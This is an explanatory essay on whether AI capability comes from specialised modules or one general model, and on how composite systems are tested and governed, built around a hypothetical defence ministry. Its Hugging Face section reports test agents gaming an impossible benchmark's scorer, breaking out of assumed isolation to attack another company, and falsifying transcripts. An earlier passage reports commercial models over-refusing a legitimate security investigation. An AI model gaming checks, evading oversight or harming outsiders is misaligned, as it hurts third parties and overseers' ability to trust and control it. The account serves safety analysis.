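The economist Robin Hanson had reached a similar conclusion by arguing that one small system was unlikely to overtake the rest of the world suddenly, because innovation rarely comes in such big lumps. In *How lumpy AI services?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson (2019) pointed out that Drexler's argument concerned the lumpiness of tasks instead. A task is lumpy if it can't be split among separate services.

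Progress can come in large advances that improve many tasks at once, even when those tasks can still be divided among specialised modules. Language models, for example, improved translation, programming and conversation together, but the tasks were no harder to divide than before.

After the release of GPT-4, Drexler returned to his report, which had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. He acknowledged that a single general technology was now providing many of these services, and that this significantly weakened his argument that a single general agent would be much more complex than a collection of services. But he noted that people can easily adapt a general model to one job with extra training or instructions, so general ability makes specialists easier to produce. He still thought that a big job has parts, and that doing it all inside one opaque system hides those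 parts without removing them.

This is a reasonable defence, but it changes the claim. In the 2019 version, broad ability was supposed to come from the services, whereas in the later version it comes from a general model and the services are ways for people to organise that model's work. Drexler's model has done fairly well as a description of AI products but rather badly as a forecast of how developers would build the skills behind them.

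### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) revived the case for specialised systems. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that this level of ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The agents would pass each task to the one with the best skills or tools for it, and break up tasks too hard for any single agent.

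Tomašev and colleagues argue that the best general model is far too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough. They expect specialised models to cost slightly less even if the best general models become much cheaper. Demand for cheaper models supports many specialised agents, and developers then compete to build better ways of coordinating them. The network's growth would also depend on the cost of connecting agents, so Tomašev and colleagues consider shared protocols such as MCP and A2A very important. A better orchestrator could make the network much more capable quite suddenly.

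Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a financial report. An orchestrator assigns one agent to search for market news and company filings, another to extract figures such as revenue and net income, and another to run code that looks for trends. The orchestrator then combines the results. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no single agent can.

The example supports specialised modules less than it seems to, because the agents differ mainly in their tools. A general model with a search engine, a document reader and permission to run code could write the report by itself. In the study of 260 configurations described in the last section, orchestrated teams did much better than single agents at financial analysis, but a single agent could already do the task.

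The hypothesis also started from a view of AI's abilities that soon became outdated. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours. By late 2026, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AI had translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and had found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. These examples don't refute the hypothesis, since long AI projects often use many agents. But a patchwork depends on agents filling gaps in each other's abilities, and those gaps have been shrinking.

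### The same model in different roles

General models are now used in all three of the ministry's fields. They led the nuclear powers in Payne's wargames and conducted the political conversations in Hackenburg's persuasion trials, and one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, found software flaws. Even Centaur, the psychology specialist, is a general model with extra training.

A supplier can make a "strategy module" by giving a general model instructions about strategy, a library of military documents and a program for checking fuel and distances. It can make a "cyber-defence module" by giving the same model a command line and access to network logs. OpenAI announced a similar product in September 2026. 林 (2026) reports that the product's "Specialist Dots" are agents for particular duties within a company (*OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*).

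The ministry would then have one model and three systems, as Sun and colleagues define those terms. The systems can differ a lot in the information they have about the crisis and in what they can do to the network, but they differ much less in skill.

One general model may even be better at the step that caused the most trouble in the ministry's composite, which was inferring that the convoys would visibly stop with the fuel scheduler offline. That inference takes some knowledge of computers, logistics and armies, and a general model given the whole problem at least has a chance of making it without being asked.

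### What 10,000 agents contributed to a proof

The most impressive recent result from a group of agents came from one general model. In September 2026, OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens.

The following week, in *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) interviewed Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems and had earlier helped to build Cicero at Meta. In the Chinese translation published by 林, Brown says he would give the multi-agent system less than 10 per cent of the credit for solving the problem. He mainly credits a very strong general model that could work for a long time and in parallel. His estimate covers only this proof.

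Brown told Patel that models do better the longer they work on a question, but that nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Using many agents lets a model do more work in the same time, but less efficiently than one agent, because no agent has all the context. In OpenAI's published tests, four agents finished some tasks in half the time at twice the cost, and sixteen continued the pattern slightly less efficiently. The gain depends heavily on the task. Brown considers web searches very easy to divide, mathematics fairly easy, and novels very hard.

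The 10 per cent figure is a judgement, because OpenAI has not tried the problem with a single agent and Brown says that nobody has good data on groups this large. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of work for one agent at the same speed. A single agent might have needed far less text because it would have had all the context, but it could still have taken decades. If the proof needed both a strong model and a practical way to run it for that long, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

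Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reaches a similar conclusion from other experiments. He finds that extra agents speed up work but help much less with solving harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly, though he would like more data.

The proof is strong evidence that large groups of agents can work productively. It is not much evidence for a patchwork of specialised modules, because the agents all ran one general model and had no separate specialist skills. OpenAI gave them very little structure. Any agent could message any other, and they took on different jobs by organising themselves into hierarchies that included something like middle managers.

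### Copies and different models

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they have learned the same things and have the same gaps. Together they have no wider a range of abilities than one copy. If the model has never learned how a neighbouring country's general staff interprets a halt in convoys, running a thousand copies won't supply that knowledge.

Different models can answer some of the questions that the others get wrong. Suppose two models can each answer 80 of 100 questions, and only 12 questions are too hard for both. A router that always chose the right model could then get 88 right, compared with 80 if the two models were copies.

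Such gains seem possible in practice. In the test on Colombian law, other models correctly answered most of the questions the best model got wrong, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses because the questions were multiple choice.

Combining different models can bring more benefit than combining copies of one model, but an integrator can easily lose that advantage. Majority voting failed to capture it in that test, as did orchestrated teams of mixed models in the study of 260 configurations. In *Why one AI is better than four*, Azhar and Warren (2026) report from their own earlier work that blending several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model.

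Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents built on one model are less likely to have conflicting aims, which is an advantage of using copies. The ministry might therefore use one model for most of the work and a different one to check the forecast. The second model would still share some of the first one's errors, but far fewer than a copy would.

### Whether one model's skills combine

A single model with two skills may still be unable to use them together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests this with soft prompts, blocks of learned numbers placed before a model's input. The researchers trained a separate block for each skill and left the model's weights unchanged. They could then load two blocks at once and see whether the model applied both skills in the right order.

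One skill moved the first digit of a number to the end, and another swapped neighbouring digits in pairs. Applied in that order, they turn 26647378 into 66473782 and then into 66747328. Other skills edited the name or the total in a record. The experiments used small models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

No model tested averaged more than 7.6 per cent accuracy when it had to apply two skills in one call. When the models applied the first skill, wrote down the result and then applied the second in another call, average accuracy was between 88.2 and 100 per cent. The 88.2 figure included a skill that had failed to train properly, and excluding that training run raised it to 98.1. For the digit tasks, two calls took about 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as one.

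A model therefore mostly cannot combine skills it has learned separately when it must use them in a single step. But the two-call version worked very well and needed no further training. It is a small composite system in which the same model does both jobs, with the written result of the first call passed to the second.

Training one skill block alongside another improved accuracy only when those two blocks were used together. On two of the models, the pair's median accuracy in one call rose to 98.0 and 95.3 per cent. When the researchers replaced the second block with a separately trained one for the same operation, the median fell to 12.7 and 0.5 per cent, even though every replacement was at least 90 per cent accurate alone. Updating one part of such a system could therefore break it, even if the new part passes all its own tests.

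Written instructions combined better than learned blocks. The researchers gave the largest model documents that explained each skill and included worked examples. When the two skills changed different fields of a record, one call using both skills came within 10 percentage points of two separate calls for 16 of 18 pairs. When both skills changed the total, their order mattered, and they still interfered with each other in all six pairs.

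The ministry's problem is closer to those six pairs, because the model has to forecast the neighbour's reaction before it can rank the plans.

These results may not apply to leading models, which are much larger and would solve the digit puzzles easily. Leading models have also learned many of their skills together, and in the same experiments the digit skills usually combined well with operations that had been present during their training. A leading model may therefore combine psychology and strategy in one call without difficulty. The study shows only that having both skills doesn't guarantee this, and that writing down the intermediate result is a simple precaution. For the ministry, that means having the 10 per cent and 2 per cent forecasts written down before the model ranks anything.

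### Why specialists persist

Tomašev and colleagues argue for specialised models mainly because of cost, which matters most when the volume of work is large. Suppose the ministry's network produces a million alerts a day. If a general model costs 1 cent per alert and a small specialist costs a twentieth of that, the daily bills are $10,000 and $500. The ministry would probably choose the specialist. On the night of the crisis, however, it needs only a few forecasts and one ranking, so it should use the best model it can get.

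The saving from using a specialised module may not last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If the prices of the specialised module and the general model both fell at that rate, the difference between their daily bills would shrink from $9,500 to about $600 in two years, and a ministry might pay that to avoid maintaining another module. But they also warn that cyber defence may keep needing the most advanced models, because attackers will use them too. A specialised module that was good enough last year could then end up costing more than it saves.

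The same alerts would arrive at about 12 a second, so speed matters. A small model can sort them as they come in and pass the few suspicious ones to a general model that takes several minutes over each.

The need to protect secret data may be the most lasting reason to use specialised modules. The best general models usually run on their makers' computers, and a defence ministry can't send its network logs and intelligence reports there unless the maker provides a sufficiently secure service. Without one, the ministry may have to run an older or smaller model on its own machines. Models can also reproduce parts of their training data, so a psychology module trained on secret reports about a neighbouring country's cabinet should be available only to people cleared to read those reports. The technicians who repair the network may lack that clearance, in which case they would need a separate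 module.

**Training for one field** can also improve performance. Centaur, for example, predicts people's choices better than the 2024 model it was made from. A buyer should compare a specialist with the best general model available now, giving both the same information, because the specialist's advantage could be much smaller or gone. Tomašev and colleagues also note that the software built around a model for one field can make the model worse at other tasks, which is a good reason not to give a specialist questions outside its field.

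A ministry may want to limit what each part can see and do. For example, it can keep secret reports from the part that controls the firewall, and give no firewall account to the part that reads those reports. If an intruder plants misleading text in the logs, these limits reduce the damage. The ministry can set them without using different models, by giving three copies of one model different accounts.

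Dividing information between agents can seriously harm their decisions, though. Azhar and Warren describe an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to reach a decision together. The evidence shared by all four favoured the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that favoured the right one. After discussion, most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was almost always right. One model, Mythos 5, chose correctly in about 85 per cent of group runs, and Azhar and Warren don't know why.

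The ministry could have this problem if all its modules have data showing that the fast plan does the least damage to the network, but only the psychology module has the report that the neighbour treats a halt in convoys as a sign of attack. An orchestrator that queries each module for facts the others lack would probably do better than an open discussion among them. Giving one agent all the evidence is simpler where secrecy rules allow it.

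### What survives if one model fills every role

If one model does the work of all three of the ministry's modules, the argument from complementary skills mostly fails. The modules no longer have different skill profiles, so averaging their answers or sending each question to the most suitable module gains little. The repair schedule is still useful, but it isn't a composite capability if a single agent with the same information and tools can produce it.

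The argument about complementary information, tools and permissions still applies if the three agents run on the same model. Spera's theorem that safe parts can form an unsafe whole does not require the parts to have different weights, so a ministry that combines the agents still has to work out what they can do together.

Written hand-offs are still worthwhile because they let officials check the forecast before it affects the ranking. In the experiments, they also moved small models from almost always failing to almost always succeeding.

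Reliability becomes harder to judge when one general model does every task. If the model wrongly treats the neighbour's leaders as willing to tolerate anything, the same error can affect its forecast of their reaction, its ranking of the plans and its check of the result. Three agreeing answers would then be little better evidence than one. With three different models, the ministry would at least have some chance of seeing conflicting answers.

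The ministry should probably start with one strong general model and give it all the data it is allowed to use. It should add separate modules where the volume of work, secrecy or permissions require them, and a different model to challenge the forecast. It should keep each addition only if it outperforms the single model on the whole task, because every extra module adds a hand-off that can fail.

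## Why testing the modules does not settle what the whole can do

Suppose each of the ministry's three suppliers delivers its module with a good test report. The psychology module predicted volunteers' choices well, the strategy module gave the same ranking on every run, and the cyber-defence module removed a practice intruder with little damage. These are component tests, which examine one module by itself. A system test would check whether the composite can do the whole task, which is to remove the intruder without alarming the neighbour.

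Testing each module separately is useful. A psychology module that can't predict what volunteers will do is unlikely to predict what a cabinet will do, and a fault is much easier to trace in one module than in three. But even if all three modules test well, much about the combined system remains unknown. Spera's theorem shows that parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together, although it doesn't show how often this happens with real modules.

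### A million combinations

Twenty modules allow 1,048,555 different combinations of two or more. Each module can be included or left out, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 selections, and 21 of those contain only one module or none. At one test a minute, day and night, testing every combination would take just under two years.

Having several versions of each module also increases the number of combinations. If each of the ministry's three modules has four versions, the composite has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible builds, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the other 63. In the soft-prompt experiments, for example, a new version of one skill that worked well alone could ruin a pair's accuracy.

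One objection is that most combinations do nothing of interest. A malware detector joined to a staff holiday planner can probably do those two tasks and nothing more. Even a promising combination may achieve nothing. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that prepare an agent for one type of task. They found that some combinations had difficulty producing a given behaviour even though they contained every ability it required. A capability closure would have listed that behaviour as reachable, so it can overstate what a composite will do in practice.

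The ministry runs only one composite, so it doesn't have to test a million, but that one keeps changing. If each of the three suppliers updates its module once a month, the ministry gets 36 new builds a year, or about one every ten days. If a system test takes two weeks, testing would fall further behind with each build. The ministry could delay the updates until it had tested them, but then it would be defending its network with a module that still had faults the supplier had already fixed in the update.

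Suppliers and regulators are in a worse position, because they don't know which combinations customers will build. They could limit testing to pairs and groups of three. With 20 modules, there are only 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which would take less than a day to test at one a minute, but this would miss any ability that needs four or more modules. The reply about uninteresting combinations is therefore fairly convincing for an integrator with a finished design, but it helps a supplier much less, because somebody still has to work out which combinations are interesting.

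### Harm depends on context

People who test a module on its own have to judge its output without knowing how someone will use it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about misuse therefore cannot be answered by looking at the model alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a fraudulent email that urges someone to open a link before a deadline. The text looks like any other work email, and the harm is in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write such emails only if it refused to write any emails, so they conclude that the main defences have to be elsewhere, such as in the software that scans incoming mail.

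They allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They originally listed intimate images made without consent too, but a reader pointed out that a model lacks the information to determine whether the person consented. They withdrew the exception, and the correction illustrates their own argument.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their blanket claim. It argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that choosing between them takes judgement. That seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor already concede part of it in their exceptions. They were also writing mainly about models that answer requests. An agent that can open the link has more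 context than a model that only writes the email. But whoever deploys the agent decides what it can open, so a dishonest user can still withhold that context.

Missing context can also make a model refuse work that it should do. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating an intrusion into its systems. Its staff sent the attacker's commands to leading commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, ran it on their own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A component test that rewarded refusals would have counted the blocked requests as successes.

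The ministry's problem is a possible accident, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider their argument weaker for accidents than for misuse, but it still applies quite well here. The supplier of the cyber-defence module can test the fast containment plan on a copy of the logistics network and measure nine hours of lost service and 1 point of damage. That test leaves out the neighbouring army, and the same plan could be harmless in a quiet month but dangerous during a standoff.

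Unlike a fraudster, the ministry wants its modules to have the context and can provide it. But the result then depends on how that context is passed between modules, which testing each module separately does not cover.

People can also exploit the missing context on purpose. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse models together even when each model is safe alone. Zhou and colleagues found that agent skills can be harmful together even when each has passed a security check. Both teams looked for harmful combinations, so their results show that these exist but not how often they would arise by accident.

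Zhou and colleagues also argue that if a composite is safe, its parts must be safe too. This follows from their assumption that joining skills only adds behaviours. That assumption doesn't hold for the ministry's system, where one part can restrain another. A module that sends any firewall command it receives is unsafe alone, but it may be acceptable if the duty officer has to approve every command. Component tests can therefore overstate a composite's danger as well as understate it.

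### Thresholds for one field at a time

AI developers often compare test results with thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cyber ability. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It reaches "Critical" if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

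OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it decided that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI instead handles persuasion through rules for users and investigations of misuse.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a wider scope. OpenAI wrote it in 2026 to meet the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian law. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But OpenAI has set no levels for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring a system after release may work better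 than testing the model beforehand.

| Ability | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | On the list of risks, with no levels yet |
| Military strategy | No category | No category |
| Moderate ability in several fields | No threshold | No tier |

The last row matters most for composites. Suppose a developer scores each field from 0 to 10 and adds safeguards at 7. Three modules that each score 6 in their own field wouldn't trigger the safeguards, but with good routing they could together do a harmful task that needs at least 5 in all three fields. A single specialist that scored 9 in one field and 1 in the others would trigger the safeguards, although it couldn't do the task.

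OpenAI comes closest to covering this case with a category called long-range autonomy. It means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The definition includes deceiving people when the attack requires it, so it joins planning, manipulation and cyber skill. However, OpenAI treats this as a subject for research and has set no threshold for it. The planned response is a report on safeguards against a misaligned model, and OpenAI requires one only if the model has already reached High or Critical in one of the main categories. A model with moderate ability in everything would not trigger it. (OpenAI also dropped the labels "low" and "medium" in 2025, because they had played no part in its decisions.)

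Thresholds for individual skills can also miss a module that mainly helps others, like the coordinators in the example by Imas and colleagues.

There are good reasons for setting thresholds this way. Experts in one field can design tests for it and agree roughly on what a dangerous result would be. Lowering every threshold to catch moderate ability would put expensive safeguards on a huge number of harmless products. A group with moderate skill in several fields also resembles many existing organisations. OpenAI's safety advisers can consider evidence beyond test scores, and the framework covers some of the agents OpenAI builds as well as its models.

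These thresholds also serve a different purpose from the ministry's. OpenAI tracks a risk only if, among other things, the harm would be new, meaning nobody could cause it in the same way with older tools. An accidental war caused by a misunderstood repair would probably fail that criterion, because governments have misread each other without AI. The ministry can reasonably conclude from a low cyber score that the module alone is unlikely to cause a new kind of catastrophe, but not that the composite is safe to use in a border crisis.

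OpenAI plans to revise the framework to better reflect the environments in which models operate (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The revised thresholds could better account for what a composite system can do, but OpenAI would still need information about systems that other organisations build.

### What the developer and the integrator don't know

A developer tests a model with the tools available at the time. Months later, the ministry may connect the model to secret reports, a firewall account and two modules from other companies. OpenAI tries to allow for such additions by testing its models at their highest settings and with the best surrounding software available, and by including a version that rarely refuses. It still treats the results of any one round as a lower bound on what the model could do, because the surrounding software keeps improving.

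That rule is a cautious policy, not a measurement of how much integrators add. Some evidence from OpenAI's tests suggests that the software and instructions around a model can greatly affect its behaviour. In a technical report on its models' behaviour, OpenAI describes testing how often a model broke into computers outside its assigned task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the company used the software and instructions from its commercial products instead of the simpler instructions it used for research models. These were preliminary experiments on one kind of task. But if a model misbehaved in 1 run out of 1,000 with its maker's software, an integrator who replaced that software could in principle see it misbehave in 1 run out of 10.

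Developers may also have little incentive to look for dangerous combinations. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a developer who built the most powerful harmful system it could around its own model might find a problem it couldn't fix in the model. It would then have to release the model knowing about the danger, so it would be more comfortable not finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer outside organisations to lead this kind of testing. OpenAI's demanding cyber tests are evidence against the most cynical version of this argument, but a company can't test combinations with a ministry's secret modules even if it wants to.

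The integrator knows what it is building, but it usually can't examine a supplier's training data or weights, and it may not know which version the supplier tested or with what tools. Under the A2A protocol, the ministry sees only what the supplier's agent returns.

Suppose the cyber-defence supplier knows that its module sometimes reports no sign of spreading when the logs are incomplete. The ministry knows that two depots lose their connection for an hour every night, which leaves gaps in their logs. Nobody knows both facts. Each is fairly harmless alone, but together they mean that the final check before the duty officer's approval could be worthless during that hour.

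The best reply is that neither side needs to know everything, because the supplier can publish its module's known weaknesses and the ministry can observe how the combined system behaves without inspecting any weights. Both would help a lot. A network engineer who read the list of weaknesses with the depots in mind could connect the incomplete logs with the nightly gaps. But the ministry won't want to tell a supplier when its depots go offline, and the supplier won't want competitors to read about its module's faults.

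Monitoring after release can't catch everything that testing the modules misses. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a developer who hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from one account and spot a pattern that isn't visible in any single request. If the ministry runs the model on its own machines to protect its secrets, the developer can't review its requests.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

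The intrusion that Hugging Face's staff were investigating came from a test at OpenAI. It is the clearest recent example of agents together doing something that tests of each agent alone would not have shown.

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal research model trained for persistence and for working with other agents. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It gave the agents no direct access to the internet and intended them to work separately. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated".

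Two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which compromised parts of that company's systems between 11 and 13 July.

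Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were probably impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

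The agents had become a composite system without an integrator, because one agent's output now affected what the others did. One agent even became a kind of orchestrator. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. It often reached them because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that helped the others. No experiment has confirmed this judgement, but if it is right, the group had a composite capability, since giving one agent more time would not have been enough. The agents ran on only two models, so their advantage probably came from sharing information and risks more than from complementary skills. Scoring each agent on its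 own task would not have measured this advantage.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs had begun to leave notes for one another on the same service, and an internal team noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had failed, responders found that agents had gained control of it. They shut the service down, and OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents found a new way to leave messages the next day. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood how important the messages were. OpenAI accepts that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response.

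Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. On 19 July, an alert triggered by separate activity on OpenAI's own systems prompted the company to investigate, and it made the connection the next day. OpenAI had full access to the agents' records, but it took 12 days from the first messages of this episode to discover what the group had done.

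The agents also tried to alter the records of their tests. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if they refer to different records. Anyone who relies on a transcript to judge a composite needs to know whether the modules could have changed it.

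OpenAI mainly replies that the test was unlike its commercial products. It attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Its automatic review system, later run on records from the incident, flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI's reply is a fair reason not to expect the same behaviour from every product that uses these models. It is less reassuring for an integrator, who may lack OpenAI's safeguards and might give agents an impossible task by mistake. It is also easier to show that a safeguard would have caught a known incident than to show that it will catch the next one.

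The lesson for testing is that OpenAI had assumed isolation without establishing it. OpenAI now warns that agents can combine flaws, login details and permissions into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". It has since separated its research systems more strictly, so that breaking into one should not be enough to reach the internet. It has also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

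The ministry could make a similar mistake even if no agent tried to cheat. It might give the psychology module secret reports but no outside connection, and the cyber-defence module a connection to its supplier but no secret reports. Each module would pass a test of these limits on its own. In the composite, however, both might write to the same log store. If the psychology module recorded its reasoning there and the cyber-defence module attached the log to a routine fault report, the supplier would receive part of a secret assessment of the neighbour's cabinet.

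## How a composite can be assessed and who answers for it

The ministry can catch a leak like that before a crisis only by examining its modules while they work together. It can start by running the whole system on simulated crises, then run it again with some modules removed to see which ones the result depends on.

### Switching modules on and off

A factorial test runs a system with every combination of its parts. Each of the ministry's three modules can be on or off, which gives eight settings. When a module is off, a general model should answer its questions with the same information and computing budget. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of control, because a test that also takes away information or budget measures several changes at once. With all three modules off, the general model answers every question, which is the single-agent baseline.

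Suppose the ministry scores each setting by how often it gets the intruder out without alarming the neighbour. The scores here are invented.

| Modules switched on | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Psychology (A) | 15 |
| Strategy (B) | 20 |
| Cyber defence (C) | 20 |
| A and B | 30 |
| A and C | 30 |
| B and C | 35 |
| All three | 80 |

The three-way interaction measures how much of the final score depends on having all three modules at once. If f is the score of a setting, it is

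f(ABC) − f(AB) − f(AC) − f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) − f(none)

which here comes to 80 − 30 − 30 − 35 + 15 + 20 + 20 − 10 = 30. The modules add 5, 10 and 10 points to the baseline separately, and each pair scores 5 points more than its members' separate gains would predict. Those gains add up to a score of 50. The composite scores 80, so the other 30 points appear only when all three modules are on.

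Some researchers use a different formula under the same name. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) subtracts only the baseline and the separate gains. In this example, that would give 45, which includes the 15 points from the pairs. A ministry comparing two suppliers' figures should check which formula each one used.

A composite capability exists when the modules together reach a standard that none reaches alone, which can happen even when the three-way interaction is zero. Suppose the baseline success rate is 10 per cent and each module adds 25 percentage points, whichever other modules are on. Single modules then score 35, pairs score 60 and the full composite scores 85, so the interaction is 85 − 180 + 105 − 10 = 0. If the ministry needs a success rate of at least 70 per cent, only the full composite is good enough. The formula does not detect this because it measures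 only whether the gains add up evenly.

The interaction can also be positive when combining all the tools works no better than using one. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, gave an AI agent 400 mathematical statements to translate into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They tried all eight combinations of three tools: error messages from Lean, a search for existing definitions, and a specialist translation model. The agent translated 19.75 per cent of the statements faithfully with no tools and 60.5 per cent with all three. By the formula above, the three-way interaction is +2.75 points. But the agent did slightly better with the error messages alone, at 61.25 per cent.

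That +2.75 could also easily be due to chance. The formula combines eight measurements, each with its own error, and Zhang and colleagues' published margins suggest an uncertainty of roughly 12 points either way. The ministry's 30-point interaction would also be uncertain, with a margin of about 23 points if it ran 100 simulated crises for each setting, or 800 in total.

The ministry could save time by removing one module at a time from the full system, but *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that this can't reveal parts that help only in combination. It instead tests four components using a carefully chosen half of the 16 settings, which is a good compromise for larger systems. But with only three modules, half the settings would not be enough to calculate the three-way interaction, so the ministry should run all eight.

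The largest weakness of testing a composite in simulation is the simulated neighbour. If the same language model plays the neighbour's cabinet and runs the psychology module, the module may score well because the simulated cabinet shares its mistakes. Simulations can also miss rare disasters. If none of 100 simulated crises ends in war, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

### Hazard analysis of the whole system

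System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the disasters that people want to prevent and works back to the decisions that could cause them. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain that accidents can happen without any part failing. They give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. By their account, its legs sent false touchdown signals as they unfolded, and the software did what its designers had asked and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

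The method has four steps. Analysts first list the losses that matter and the hazards, or system states that could lead to those losses. For the ministry, one loss is a war and one hazard is an unexplained halt in military traffic. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders and what information comes back. Next, they look for ways each order could be unsafe. Finally, they work out why someone might give an unsafe order, or why a good order might not have its intended effect.

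Leveson and Thomas identify four ways in which an order can be unsafe. The table applies them to taking the fuel scheduler offline.

| What goes wrong | Example at the ministry |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order | The intruder scrambles the convoy schedules |
| Someone gives the order when it is dangerous | The convoys stop during a standoff |
| The order comes at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence | The scheduler goes offline before the private message reaches the neighbour's general staff |
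| The effect ends too soon or lasts too long | The scheduler comes back online while the intruder still has access |

The third row shows a gap in the ministry's plan. The orchestrator recommended a repair and a private message but did not specify which should come first. The ministry can now add a rule that nobody interrupts the convoys until the general staff has the message.

The fourth step often reveals a false belief. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) attributes the lander's crash to software that wrongly treated the spacecraft as having landed. In the ministry's composite, the orchestrator could give the psychology module an equally false picture by describing a halt in convoys as "maintenance".

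*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to AI agents. Its example is a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because of its user's medical appointment, then reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. The paper turns the results into rules that block an action, require it, allow it, or make the agent ask first. Software outside the agent would enforce these rules. For example, the ministry could block secret reports from reaching any module with an outside connection, and require confirmation before any disconnection.

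They tested the idea with Alloy, a program that searches a simplified model of a system for sequences of steps that break a rule. Alloy quickly found leaks when there were no restrictions and found none once the restrictions were in place. This is encouraging but preliminary, because Alloy searched only a limited number of steps in a model of the design and did not test a working agent.

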